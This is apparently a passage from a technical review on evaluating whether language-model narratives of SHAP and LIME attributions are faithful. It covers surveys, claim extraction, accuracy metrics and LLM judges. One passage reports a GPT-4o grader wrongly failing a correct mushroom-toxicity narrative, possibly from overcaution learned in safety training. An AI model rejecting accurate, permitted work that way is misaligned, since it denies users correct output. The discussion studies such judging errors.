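Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who trusts a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

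This objection doesn't apply to signal faithfulness, which anyone with the table can check. Whether a survey can measure it depends on what the participants saw.

Martens and colleagues ran three surveys on their narratives for SHAP values. In one, 66 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each read narratives about two predictions and said whether each one gave "a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction". They said yes in 93.2% of cases, but they did not have the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed if a narrative reversed the direction of a feature's effect. In another survey, 36 data scientists who also saw the SHAP values and a chart said yes in 77.8% of cases, and five of them objected that the narratives made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. Their rate may be lower because they had more information or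 because data scientists are more critical readers.

Fluent text can hide even simple errors. Martens and colleagues describe their sample narratives as understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed. One of them, about a refused loan, describes the applicant as living in their own house, but the accompanying feature list shows that the applicant rents.

The remaining survey tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people played a bank employee and answered four kinds of questions about credit decisions, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

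| Task | Correct with narrative | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that fits the narrative or chart | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (same decision as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

This is better evidence than the ratings, because the first two tasks have right answers that depend on the model. The differences on those tasks were statistically significant and suggest that these narratives conveyed the main reasons well. But each participant saw only four narratives, and every question concerned a different applicant, so some of the gap may come from easier cases. The third task tests whether people understood the text, which they could do equally well if it were false. None of the surveys measured how often the narratives contradicted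 the SHAP values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier user surveys in general, saying they focused on preferences and did not examine faithfulness.

Ratings by language models may be just as insensitive. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, varying the prediction model, attribution method, language model and prompt style. Some prompts included SHAP or LIME attributions, and others included none. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

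The average score was 4.28 with either SHAP or LIME and 4.24 without attributions. Only relevance to experts improved significantly, from 3.78 to about 3.95. Scores varied far more with the choice of language model, from an average of 3.90 for Llama-3 to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the two judges.

When scoring accuracy, the judges were instructed not to penalise an explanation for lacking information that its prompt had not supplied. An explanation written without attributions could therefore get full marks for accuracy by correctly repeating the forecast and the previous weeks' consumption, even though the language model that wrote it had no information about how the forecasting model had weighed that consumption. The study shows that such an explanation can seem almost as good as one based on attributions, but not whether the two are equally faithful to the forecasting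 model, so it doesn't settle whether attributions are worth supplying. It also covers only three test weeks from one household, with no human readers, and Lukassen and colleagues note that they did not measure whether the explanations help anyone make better decisions.

NEURON's results look more favourable to narratives. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the system's narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP output by having a language model score both from 0 to 1 on four criteria they call human-aligned.

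| Criterion | Narrative | SHAP text |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.761 | 0.753 |
| Plausibility | 0.852 | 0.707 |
| Usefulness | 0.823 | 0.502 |
| Sensemaking | 0.793 | 0.270 |
| Average | 0.807 | 0.558 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that narratives outperform SHAP on all four criteria, including faithfulness. But the difference in faithfulness is only 0.008, well within the variation between runs, and it contributes almost nothing to the gap between the averages. The judge rated the narratives much more useful and easier to make sense of, but about as faithful as the SHAP text. The comparison is also uneven, because the narrator had the patient's notes and a list of clinical thresholds that the SHAP text did not include.

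The narratives' coverage averaged 94%, but only 72% of the required items had the right name, value and direction. All these figures come from 30 runs on the same patient's data, so they show how much the wording varies but are weak evidence of how the system would do with other patients. No clinicians took part. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the narrator still added information from outside its input, and that a smaller model sometimes listed two heart drugs that the patient was not receiving.

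In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. The model was explaining its own answers, so the result may not carry over fully to narration.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested the effect of adding a narrative, though with language models as the readers. The experiment corrupted the past consumption figures in 60 energy forecasts and recalculated the predictions and SHAP values. The readers recognised 30% of the corrupted cases as unreliable when given only the features and SHAP values, but only 15% when also given a narrative. The narratives described the attributions faithfully, and the attributions were consistent with the forecasting model's inputs, but the consumption figures in those inputs were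 false.

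## Extracting claims and comparing them with the signal

A lender may send out thousands of narratives, and a person needs a minute or two to check each one against the loan table. A program can compare two tables instantly, but it can't interpret a phrase like "your balance didn't help either." The usual solution is for a language model, called the extractor, to turn the narrative back into a small table of claims, which ordinary code then compares with the signal. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed this method for SHAP narratives. He and Martens later adopted it, as did Van den Bulck and colleagues.

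### From prose to a table of claims

The extractor's prompt describes the dataset and the outcome the model predicts, lists the model's features with short descriptions, and includes the narrative. It omits the attributions and the applicant's values because the extractor could copy them instead of reading the narrative. The list covers all the model's features, not only the few the narrator received, so it doesn't reveal which ones the narrative should mention.

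For each feature it finds in the narrative, the extractor returns a rank, a sign and a value. The rank is the feature's place in the order of importance that the text implies, regardless of direction. The sign is +1 if the text says the feature pushed the prediction towards the outcome in question, and −1 if away from it. For the loan model the outcome is default, so "counted against you" means +1. The value is the applicant's own figure, if the text gives one. He and Martens tell the extractor to return "None" for descriptions such as "many" or "often".

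The extractor also records any reason the narrative gives for a feature's effect. The accuracy scores don't include these reasons, though Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to judge them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model.

### Scoring a narrative about the declined loan

Suppose a narrator explains the refusal like this:

> Your account balance of 150 euros raised the estimated risk the most, followed by the 48-month repayment period. Your payment record came third and also raised the risk. Your two years in your current job raised it the least.

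An accurate extractor would return the first entry in each cell below, and the code would compare it with the second, which comes from the signal.

| Feature | Rank (text / signal) | Sign (text / signal) | Value (text / signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 1 / 2, wrong | + / + | 150 / 150 |
| Loan term | 2 / 1, wrong | + / + | 48 / 48 |
| Payment record | 3 / 3 | + / −, wrong | none / 0 missed |
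| Time in current job | 4 / 4 | + / + | 2 / 1, wrong |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use one formula for all three accuracies:

accuracy = Σ [xⱼ = xⱼ*] / (n − u)

Here xⱼ is the extracted rank, sign or value of feature j, and xⱼ* is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. n is the number of features found in the narrative, and u is the number of those for which the text doesn't state that rank, sign or value. The sum also skips these u features. Rank accuracy is therefore 2/4 and sign accuracy 3/4. Two of the three values stated in the narrative are correct, so value accuracy is 2/3.

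He and Martens changed the treatment of missing items. For M narratives with n features each, their formula is:

accuracy = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ / (M × n)

The term cᵢⱼ equals 1 if the item for feature j is correct in narrative i or missing from it, and 0 if it is wrong. Rank and sign accuracy for the loan narrative stay the same, but value accuracy rises to 3/4, because the missing value for the payment record now counts as correct.

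Both formulas allow for the narrators' freedom to leave numbers out. But a narrative with no numbers gets a perfect value accuracy from the second formula and no score from the first, which would divide zero by zero. With the second formula, a narrator can also raise its score by deleting a wrong number instead of correcting it. Value accuracies from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

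Neither formula catches a false description in words. The applicant has missed no payments, but if the narrative mentioned "your occasional missed payments", the extractor would return no value to check.

### Errors in the order

The loan narrative's only ordering mistake is swapping the balance and the term. Rank accuracy counts this as two errors because both features end up in the wrong place. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point this out and suggest Kendall's tau as a possible alternative. Tau is the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Four features form six pairs, and the loan narrative reverses one of them, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

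| Order in the narrative | Rank accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Term, balance, payment record, job (correct) | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| Balance, term, payment record, job | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| Balance, payment record, job, term | 0/4 | 0.00 |
| Job, payment record, balance, term | 0/4 | −1.00 |

Rank accuracy gives the last two narratives the same score, although one misplaces a single feature and the other reverses the whole order.

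Rank accuracy also penalizes omissions unevenly. If a narrative leaves out the loan term and puts the other three features in the right order, the extractor ranks them first, second and third. Their true ranks are second, third and fourth, so rank accuracy is 0/3. If the narrative instead leaves out the job, which ranks last, it scores 3/3. Tau, calculated on the features the narrative mentions, would be 1 in both cases.

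Neither measure depends on how far apart the attributions are. Swapping two features with attributions of 0.101 and 0.100 counts as much as swapping the term (0.18) and the balance (0.10), although the first swap would hardly mislead anyone. Weighting the errors, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also suggest, could fix this.

### Scores for features and for whole narratives

Van den Bulck and colleagues used the first formula to score five narrators, each of which explained 400 unfavourable decisions. The scores cover the three most important features, and value accuracy also covers any other feature the narrative mentions.

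| Narrator | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five narrators copied values fairly reliably, but they differed widely in how accurately they reported signs and ranks. Claude's rank accuracy of 92.4% means about 23 misplaced features per 100 narratives. If every error came from swapping two features, about one narrative in nine would have the wrong order.

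Many narratives can contain errors even when average accuracy is high. He and Martens started from 100 narratives with average accuracies of 90.0% for rank, 95.8% for sign and 99.0% for value, and the method flagged 31 of them for at least one error. An applicant receives only one narrative, so the share of narratives with no errors seems more useful to a lender than the averages.

People make such mistakes too. Members of the team behind the 2024 study wrote 60 narratives, following the same instructions as the language models. The value accuracy of these narratives was 93% to 95% over four rounds of extraction, slightly lower than that of each of the four models.

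### How reliable the extractor is

These scores are only as accurate as the extractor, which can miss an error or report one that isn't there.

To test for missed errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write a narrative from each shuffled table. GPT-4o then extracted the claims from each narrative, and the code compared them with the original tables. The code found a rank or sign error in every narrative.

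To test for false alarms, the researchers ran the method on the 60 handwritten narratives, and it flagged eight. On inspection, seven contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle, and one was correct. The researchers assumed that the 52 unflagged narratives were correct, because the extractor had missed nothing in the first test. That gives one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

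Samples this small leave the error rates uncertain. An extractor that missed 5% of faulty narratives would still catch 60 out of 60 about one time in 20. One false alarm in 53 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 10%. A lender that sends out 10,000 correct explanations could therefore get anywhere from a handful of false alarms to about a thousand.

The altered narratives were also easy to catch. Shuffling four values misplaces about three features on average, and a narrative counted as caught if the extractor revealed at least one error. If the extractor overlooked one error in five, independently each time, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time. Real narratives contain fewer errors to find. The 31 flagged narratives in He and Martens' starting set had about two reported errors each, and a narrative whose only error is a reversed sign has just one.

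In later work, He and Martens chose not to look for missed errors, partly because there were too many unflagged narratives to read by hand and partly because the 2024 test had found none. But they used five other models as extractors, so the 2024 result may not apply to them.

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested their extractor more directly. They chose Grok 4.20, from a company that had produced none of their narrators, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. They checked its output by hand for 100 narratives, five for each combination of narrator and dataset, and found it fully correct for 94. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong selection of the top three features and one missed probability.

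This is a stricter test because each narrative makes about nine claims about the top three features alone, and a narrative fails if even one claim is misread. Grok therefore misread fewer than 1% of individual claims. For whole narratives, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

The extractor's one wrong sign in about 300 is negligible when the narrator is GPT-4o mini, which got 29% of signs wrong. It matters more for Claude, which got only 1.4% wrong, because with a sample of this size the extractor's true error rate for signs could be as high as 1.8%. Some of Claude's apparent errors may therefore be the extractor's. Van den Bulck and colleagues reduced this risk by rechecking the extractions behind every significant difference they reported between social groups.

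Extractors also disagree with one another. He and Martens had five models each read the same 100 narratives five times, at the setting that minimises randomness. Rank accuracy ranged from 0.847 in one of Llama 3.3's runs to 0.922 in one of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Sign accuracy varied less, from 0.940 to 0.965, and value accuracy hardly varied at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, with the same rank accuracy in every run, but this doesn't prove that its readings were right.

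Much of the disagreement comes from vague wording, such as "slightly" and "minor" in the football narrative. When He and Martens took a majority vote of all five models, there were fewer mistakes, but some remained. Of the 18 wrong votes they examined, ten had two models that read the text correctly, four had one, and four had none. DeepSeek was right in 13 of the 18, so the weaker models had often outvoted the best one. Where even good extractors disagree about the order, an applicant probably can't work it out either, so a flag may be useful even if the narrative isn't strictly wrong.

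### Membership, direction and coverage

Pratama and Tseng propose three simpler checks, each of which a narrative passes or fails:

- **Membership:** every feature that the narrative names must be on the list that the narrator received.
- **Direction:** for every named feature, the direction in the text must match the sign of the attribution.
- **Coverage:** the narrative should name the feature with the largest attribution.

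This kind of coverage is much weaker than SHAP-mass coverage, which depends on all the important features.

Pratama and Tseng applied the checks to one narrative, about a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model predicted a 94% probability of default, and the loan amount had by far the largest attribution, at +0.33. The narrative failed all three checks. It never mentioned the loan amount, and it was the only narrative that cited an unlisted feature, the applicant's age. It also described age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk, although all three had negative attributions. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case does not show how often such failures occur.

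Under the membership rule, a narrative fails if the extractor returns a feature that the prediction model doesn't have. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instead drop such features from their accuracy calculations, so inventing one doesn't lower the narrator's score.

A program can check membership and coverage by searching for names, if it has a list of synonyms such as "repayment period" for "loan term". Evidence identifiers make this easier, provided the narrator attaches them correctly. Checking direction also requires interpreting the sentence. This check measures sign accuracy and passes only if it is 100%.

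Pratama and Tseng call the three checks necessary but not sufficient. The narrative about the declined loan passes the membership and coverage checks because it names only listed features and includes the term. It fails the direction check because of what it says about the payment record. If that statement were corrected, the narrative would pass all three checks even though the order and the number of years would still be wrong.

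### Checking the arithmetic and the numbers

If a narrative states the contributions as numbers, a program can add them up. "The term added 18 points, the balance 10 and the job 3, and the payment record took off 6" takes the estimate from 20% to the correct 45%. If the narrative wrongly had the payment record adding 6 points, the total would be 57% and the check would fail. But the check would miss a swap between the term's 18 points and the balance's 10, because the total would stay the same.

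A program can also check whether each number in the explanation appears in the signal. It would flag "two years in your current job" if it recognises numbers written as words. But it would miss the swapped 18 and 10, since both figures are in the table.

In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) built these two checks into a four-layer audit. They used data on 9,167 American pupils to estimate how much taking an advanced mathematics course would raise each pupil's chance of going to a four-year college. A statistical model made the estimates, and an attribution method split each one into a baseline, several contributions and a remainder. A large language model then put the results into words. The researchers trained a small language model, with about two billion active parameters, to produce the estimate, the contributions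 and the explanation from the pupil's record alone.

The small model makes the estimate itself, so it is not a narrator, but the audit still shows how much each kind of check can establish. The table gives the audit's results for 1,834 pupils whose records the researchers kept out of the training data.

| Layer | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text and arithmetic | The parts add up to the estimate, each cited feature appears with its value and contribution, and every number in the text comes from the stated parts | 98.8% passed in full, and the sums were right in 99.7% |
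| Influence | The explanation cites the features that matter most | Same top feature as the statistical model for 81% of pupils |
| Decision | The recommendation is the right one | Same as the statistical model for 98.1% |
| Harm | The model doesn't recommend the course to pupils whom it would harm | Recommended to all 34 pupils for whom the statistical model advised against it |

The third result is good because the small model recommended the course to every pupil, and the statistical model recommended it to 98.1% of them. A fixed rule of always recommending the course would have scored the same.

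The first layer compares the text with the small model's own figures, so it tests only whether the explanation is consistent with itself. For one pupil, the statistical model estimated a gain of 21.5 percentage points and the small model 32.9. The small model also reported that the combination of the pupil's mathematics score and the school's climate added 7.3 points, whereas the statistical model had it subtracting 1.6. Yet the small model's figures added up exactly:

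0.2289 + 0.0731 − 0.0463 + 0.0383 + 0.0306 + 0.0147 − 0.0101 = 0.3292

The last number is the remainder, which the small model also generates. A language model that can generate any remainder can make any list of contributions add up. For a narrator, code should therefore take the remainder from the signal.

Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. When they trained the small model on the true effects, it never cited an irrelevant feature. When they trained it on a realistic statistical model's estimates, about 26% of the features it cited were irrelevant. In both cases, the figures and categories in 99.8% of explanations matched the model's own breakdown.

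### Which check catches which error

The next table applies the checks to single errors in an otherwise correct narrative about the declined loan. It assumes that the extractor reads the text correctly and that the narrative gives the applicant's values but not the size of each contribution.

| Error | Accuracy scores | Membership | Direction | Coverage | Number lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
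| Ranks the balance above the term | Yes (rank) | No | No | No | No |
| Says the payment record raised the risk | Yes (sign) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gives two years in the job instead of one | Yes (value) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves out the loan term | Yes (rank) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Leaves out the job | No | No | No | No | No |
| Adds "marital status" as a fifth factor | No | Yes | No | No | No |
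| Mentions "occasional missed payments" | No | No | No | No | No |

A lender could catch most of these errors by combining extraction with a membership check and a fuller measure of completeness, which would also detect the missing job. The false remark about missed payments would still go undetected unless the extractor returned descriptions as well as numbers and the code had a rule for deciding whether "occasional" can mean zero.

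### Similarity to a human-written text

An older way to score generated text is to compare it with a text that a person wrote for the same case. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried two such measures, cosine similarity and BLEURT. For cosine similarity, a language model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. BLEURT is a model trained to score how well one text matches another.

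Both measures roughly reflect what a text is about. For each of the 60 handwritten narratives, the researchers used each measure to find the most similar of 60 narratives by GPT-4o. The match was about the same case 42 times with cosine similarity and 29 times with BLEURT.

They are much worse at noticing false claims. Changing "lowered" to "raised" in a narrative about the declined loan reverses a claim but leaves nearly every other word in place. When narrators wrote from tables with the order and the signs reversed, average rank accuracy fell from at least 0.82 to at most 0.06. Average cosine similarity fell by no more than 0.011, from about 0.93. The four narrators' averages for ordinary narratives differed by up to 0.008, so a drop of that size could just as well come from switching narrators. BLEURT fell by 0.009 to 0.025, from just over 0.5.

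These measures also need a handwritten text for every case, which a lender with thousands of applicants won't have. And handwritten texts may be wrong or unclear, as at least seven of the 60 in this study were.

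## Using a second language model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the signals and the narrative together and compares them. It returns a grade, such as 4 out of 5, or a verdict, such as "accept" or "reject". By contrast, an extractor reads the narrative without the signals, and ordinary code then compares the extractor's output with the signals.

A second language model is suited to checking claims that don't fit into a table of ranks, signs and values. For the declined loan, it could compare the false remark about "occasional missed payments" with the entry "no missed payments" and reject the text. It could also flag the text if the sentence about the unverified income makes that sound like the reason for the refusal.

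Checks on structured claims can also report errors that the text doesn't contain. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a narrator described how the importance of a feature had changed over six months and attached a list of machine-readable claims. A program found a correct trend claim in the list for 86% of 400 narratives in one condition and 74% in another. Claude Opus 5, which saw only the prose, identified the right trend for 99.75% in both. In all 158 cases that the program counted as failures, the narrator had listed the change under a different type of claim. Strictly speaking, Claude worked as an extractor here rather than a judge, since it had no access to the signals.

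A language model acting as a judge can be influenced by the wording it assesses. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness*, two language models estimated how far off an energy forecast was, choosing among four ranges. They always had the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics. They were right 45% of the time without a narrative, 48% with the correct narrative and 46% with a narrative about a different week. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.81 without a narrative to 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise with the wrong narrative is small and only borderline significant, and, unlike a judge's prompt, the prompt didn't ask the models to check the narrative. Still, they had the figures they needed to notice that it described another forecast.

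### Explingo's narrator and grader

Zytek and colleagues built Explingo, an early system of this kind, in 2024. It used GPT-4o, then a leading model, as both the narrator and the judge, which they call the grader. The narrator received the features with the largest SHAP values, each with its name, value and attribution, and a sentence about what the model being explained predicts. Users could add a few handwritten example narratives to set the style.

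The grader gives four grades:

| Grade | What it measures | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether everything in the narrative is correct (omissions are allowed) | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | Whether it gives every feature with its value and direction | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Fluency | How closely its style matches the examples | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | How short it is | 0 to 4 | 1 |

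The weights give each grade a maximum of 4, for a total of up to 16. Ordinary code calculates conciseness from the number of words. If the limit is 10 words per feature, a narrative about the loan's four features gets 4 points up to 40 words, 3 at 50 and none at 80 or more. GPT-4o gives each of the other three grades five times, and the system takes the average. At least four of the five always agreed, but consistent grades can still be wrong.

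To develop the accuracy prompt, Zytek and colleagues put together 50 pairs of SHAP explanations and narratives. The narrative was accurate in 34 pairs, though some left out or rounded values. Eight narratives contained a wrong value, and another eight a wrong direction. When the first prompt asked only how accurate the information was, GPT-4o regularly missed wrong directions if the values were right, and it marked accurate narratives as inaccurate for omitting values. Zytek and colleagues added instructions on both points, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and kept revising until the grades matched the human labels in at least 95% of cases. The final prompt matched 48 of the 50 labels (96%). Agreement was also 96% on a second set of 50 pairs, used for completeness.

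The grader made two accuracy errors. It passed one inaccurate narrative and failed one accurate narrative. Passing an inaccurate narrative matters more for a lender, and the relevant rate is 1 in 16, because only 16 of the 50 narratives were inaccurate. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 30%. The researchers also measured the 96% figure on the same pairs they had used to improve the prompt, so the grader would probably do worse on new texts.

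They then generated 2,197 narratives about house prices, pupils' results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. Writing and grading them cost $8.44 in total, less than half a cent each. The table gives the average weighted grades for the basic prompt with different numbers of handwritten examples.

| Examples | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
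| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 3.69 | 3.71 | 13.93 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |

A single example made the narratives much shorter and closer to the desired style, but the accuracy grade fell by almost a fifth. Zytek and colleagues suggest that examples complicate the task, or that some of them were inaccurate.

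Grading errors may explain some of the fall. The researchers used nine sets of examples in different styles and published separate grades for each set in their two best settings, which combined one handwritten example with one or three generated ones. Seven of the nine sets scored at least 3.5 for accuracy, but one of the two mushroom sets scored 1.76 and one of the two PDF sets scored zero. These two sets account for nearly nine-tenths of the accuracy points lost.

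The examples in the PDF set use phrases like "the larger file size". The grader had the file's size but no typical size to compare it with, and Zytek and colleagues think it may have marked such phrases as inaccurate for that reason. A judge without the averages can't tell true comparisons from false ones, so it needs them as much as the narrator does. However, Explingo's narrator didn't have them either and was presumably imitating the examples. The score of zero is harsh but defensible if a narrative may state only what the signals support.

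In the mushroom case, the grader was clearly wrong. It gave a zero to a narrative that presented a mushroom's broad gills and lack of smell as signs that it was poisonous, which was correct because both features had positive attributions. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o overly cautious about poisonous mushrooms. Another possible explanation is that the statement contradicted what GPT-4o had learned about them. A sample narrative in the same style treats the same two features as signs that a mushroom is safe.

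The system kept only the generated examples that the grader scored highly. Narratives written with the help of these examples then got better scores from the same grader, which would happen even if the grader's standards were wrong. The size of the improvement is also unclear. The paper reports an average accuracy of 3.80 for these settings, but its figures for the nine sets average 3.2, about the same as with one handwritten example.

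### Accepting and rejecting explanations

Mermigkis and colleagues had judges accept or reject each text. They used five kinds of signal: SHAP values for a model of incomes, LIME attributions for diamond prices, importance scores from an interpretable model of wine quality, heatmaps for images, and word-by-word attributions for film reviews. The first three describe a model's general behaviour rather than a single decision.

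The researchers chose one open model from each of three families, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Each model served as both narrator and judge, but never judged its own texts. The researchers prompted the judge to consider faithfulness, coherence, completeness and invented content in turn, then return a verdict, a short justification and one of six error types.

Each narrator wrote texts until a judge had rejected 200 of them. The researchers labelled all the texts by hand and found faults in 22% of GPT-OSS's, 32.5% of DeepSeek's and 41% of Qwen3's. Judges from the other two families assessed each narrator's texts.

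The paper defines a "false positive" as a faithful text that the judge rejected. But its counts add up to the 209 faulty texts it reports for GPT-OSS only if the term means a faulty text that the judge accepted. With that meaning, the rejections by one judge for each narrator also come to exactly 200, the stopping limit. The following table therefore uses the second meaning. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the share of accepted texts that were faulty.

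| Narrator | Judge | Judge's accuracy | Faulty texts accepted | Faithful texts rejected | Faulty share of accepted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Qwen3 | 95.2% | 27 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3% | 200 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS | 90.0% | 53 of 234 | 19 of 486 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | 81.8% | 51 of 234 | 80 of 486 | 11.2% |
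| Qwen3 | GPT-OSS | 89.5% | 18 of 188 | 30 of 271 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 184 of 188 | 3 of 271 | 40.7% |

The judge in the best pair accepted 13% of the faulty texts, or about one in eight, even though its accuracy was 95.2%. Most of the texts were faithful, so accuracy mainly reflects how the judge treated those, and even a useless judge can have a fairly high accuracy. DeepSeek accepted almost all of GPT-OSS's texts and scored 76.3%, while a program that accepted every text would have scored 77.8%.

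Using Qwen3 as judge still cut the share of faulty texts among those that would reach a reader from 22% to under 4%. At that rate, a lender sending out 10,000 accepted explanations would send about 360 faulty ones.

Mermigkis and colleagues call Qwen3 the strongest judge, but GPT-OSS did better on DeepSeek's texts, the only ones that both judged. The two accepted about the same number of faulty texts, but Qwen3 rejected four times as many faithful ones. How well a model judges seems to depend partly on which narrator wrote the texts.

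### Inserted errors and second attempts

The researchers also inserted errors into valid explanations. They swapped the most important feature with another, swapped two minor ones, negated a relation, left out a feature, added an invented statement, or cut the text short. With the full prompt, Qwen3 scored 100%, GPT-OSS 96.7% and DeepSeek 40%. Without the 15 instructions on what to check, the scores fell to 93.3%, 90% and 23.3%.

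These scores are consistent with a test of 30 texts, all of them faulty. If so, the 15 instructions helped each of the two better judges catch only two more texts. A judge that rejected everything would also have scored 100%, so the test does not measure false alarms. Inserting errors lets the tester cover rare kinds of error and know the right answer without labelling anything, but a fair test also needs unaltered texts.

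When a judge rejects a text, the system adds its justification to the narrator's prompt and asks for a corrected version, up to ten times. Mermigkis and colleagues tried this on 65 faulty texts, 35 with natural errors and 30 with inserted ones, using the four pairs in which DeepSeek was not the judge. Three pairs ended with 63 accepted texts and one with 64. The best pair, GPT-OSS with Qwen3, needed one or two rounds for about three-quarters of the texts. They estimate that each explanation takes five to seven model calls and about three minutes. That could be acceptable when a bank explains a loan refusal, but perhaps not in a live chat.

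They call this a convergence rate of 97%. It measures how often the judge eventually said yes, and they don't report checking the final texts by hand. This matters because every new draft gives a faulty text another chance to get through. Suppose a narrator never manages to correct its mistake and the judge accepts 13% of faulty drafts, independently each time. The chance that it accepts at least one of ten is

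1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

Real narrators correct many of their mistakes, so the share of faulty texts among the 63 is probably much lower. But acceptance after many rounds is weaker evidence that a text is correct than acceptance at the first attempt. He and Martens used feedback from a table of extracted errors, which at least points the narrator to a specific figure.

### Do narrators and judges make the same mistakes?

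A judge that shares the narrator's weaknesses tends to miss the errors it should catch. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. If two models choose the same wrong answer and one acts as judge, it marks the other's answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

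The usual remedy for a judge's bias toward its own texts is to choose a judge from a different model family than the writer, as Mermigkis and colleagues did. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the grades of two judges from different families for the same reason. But one of their judges, DeepSeek-R1, had also written some of the texts, and averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If DeepSeek-R1 overrated its own texts by 0.4 points and the other judge was fair, the average would still be 0.2 points too high.

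More recent evidence suggests that changing the family helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three models from Google's Gemini family. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the figure was 0.56. The researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

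effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the result is about 1.4, so a unanimous vote by these three is much weaker evidence than it appears.

The correlation between leading models and small open ones was far lower, at 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time, against 92% for the trio. Adding weaker judges therefore gave mixed results. A panel of six leading and five small models was less accurate than the trio on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

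Some shared errors may come from the standard rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, called a decision model. The cause could be shared training, unstated conventions in the criteria, or disagreement among the human raters, and the paper's data can't separate these explanations. A rule such as "the narrative must be faithful" leaves many conventions unstated, such as whether "slightly" is acceptable for the most important feature.

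These studies didn't test explanations of structured signals, where the problem may be smaller. A judge in a multiple-choice test can't look up an answer it doesn't know, but a judge of the loan narrative has the table and can see that the payment record has a minus sign without knowing anything about lending. Shared beliefs should matter most when a signal contradicts them. If narrator and judge have both learned that short records are risky, the narrator is more likely to reverse that minus sign and the judge is more likely to miss the error.

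Mermigkis and colleagues never let a model judge texts from its own family, so their results can't show how much this separation helped. They do show that separation isn't enough, because Qwen3 accepted 27 of GPT-OSS's 209 faulty texts and DeepSeek accepted 200, though neither judge is from GPT-OSS's family. A lender should establish that a judge can detect errors before considering its family.

### Comparison with people

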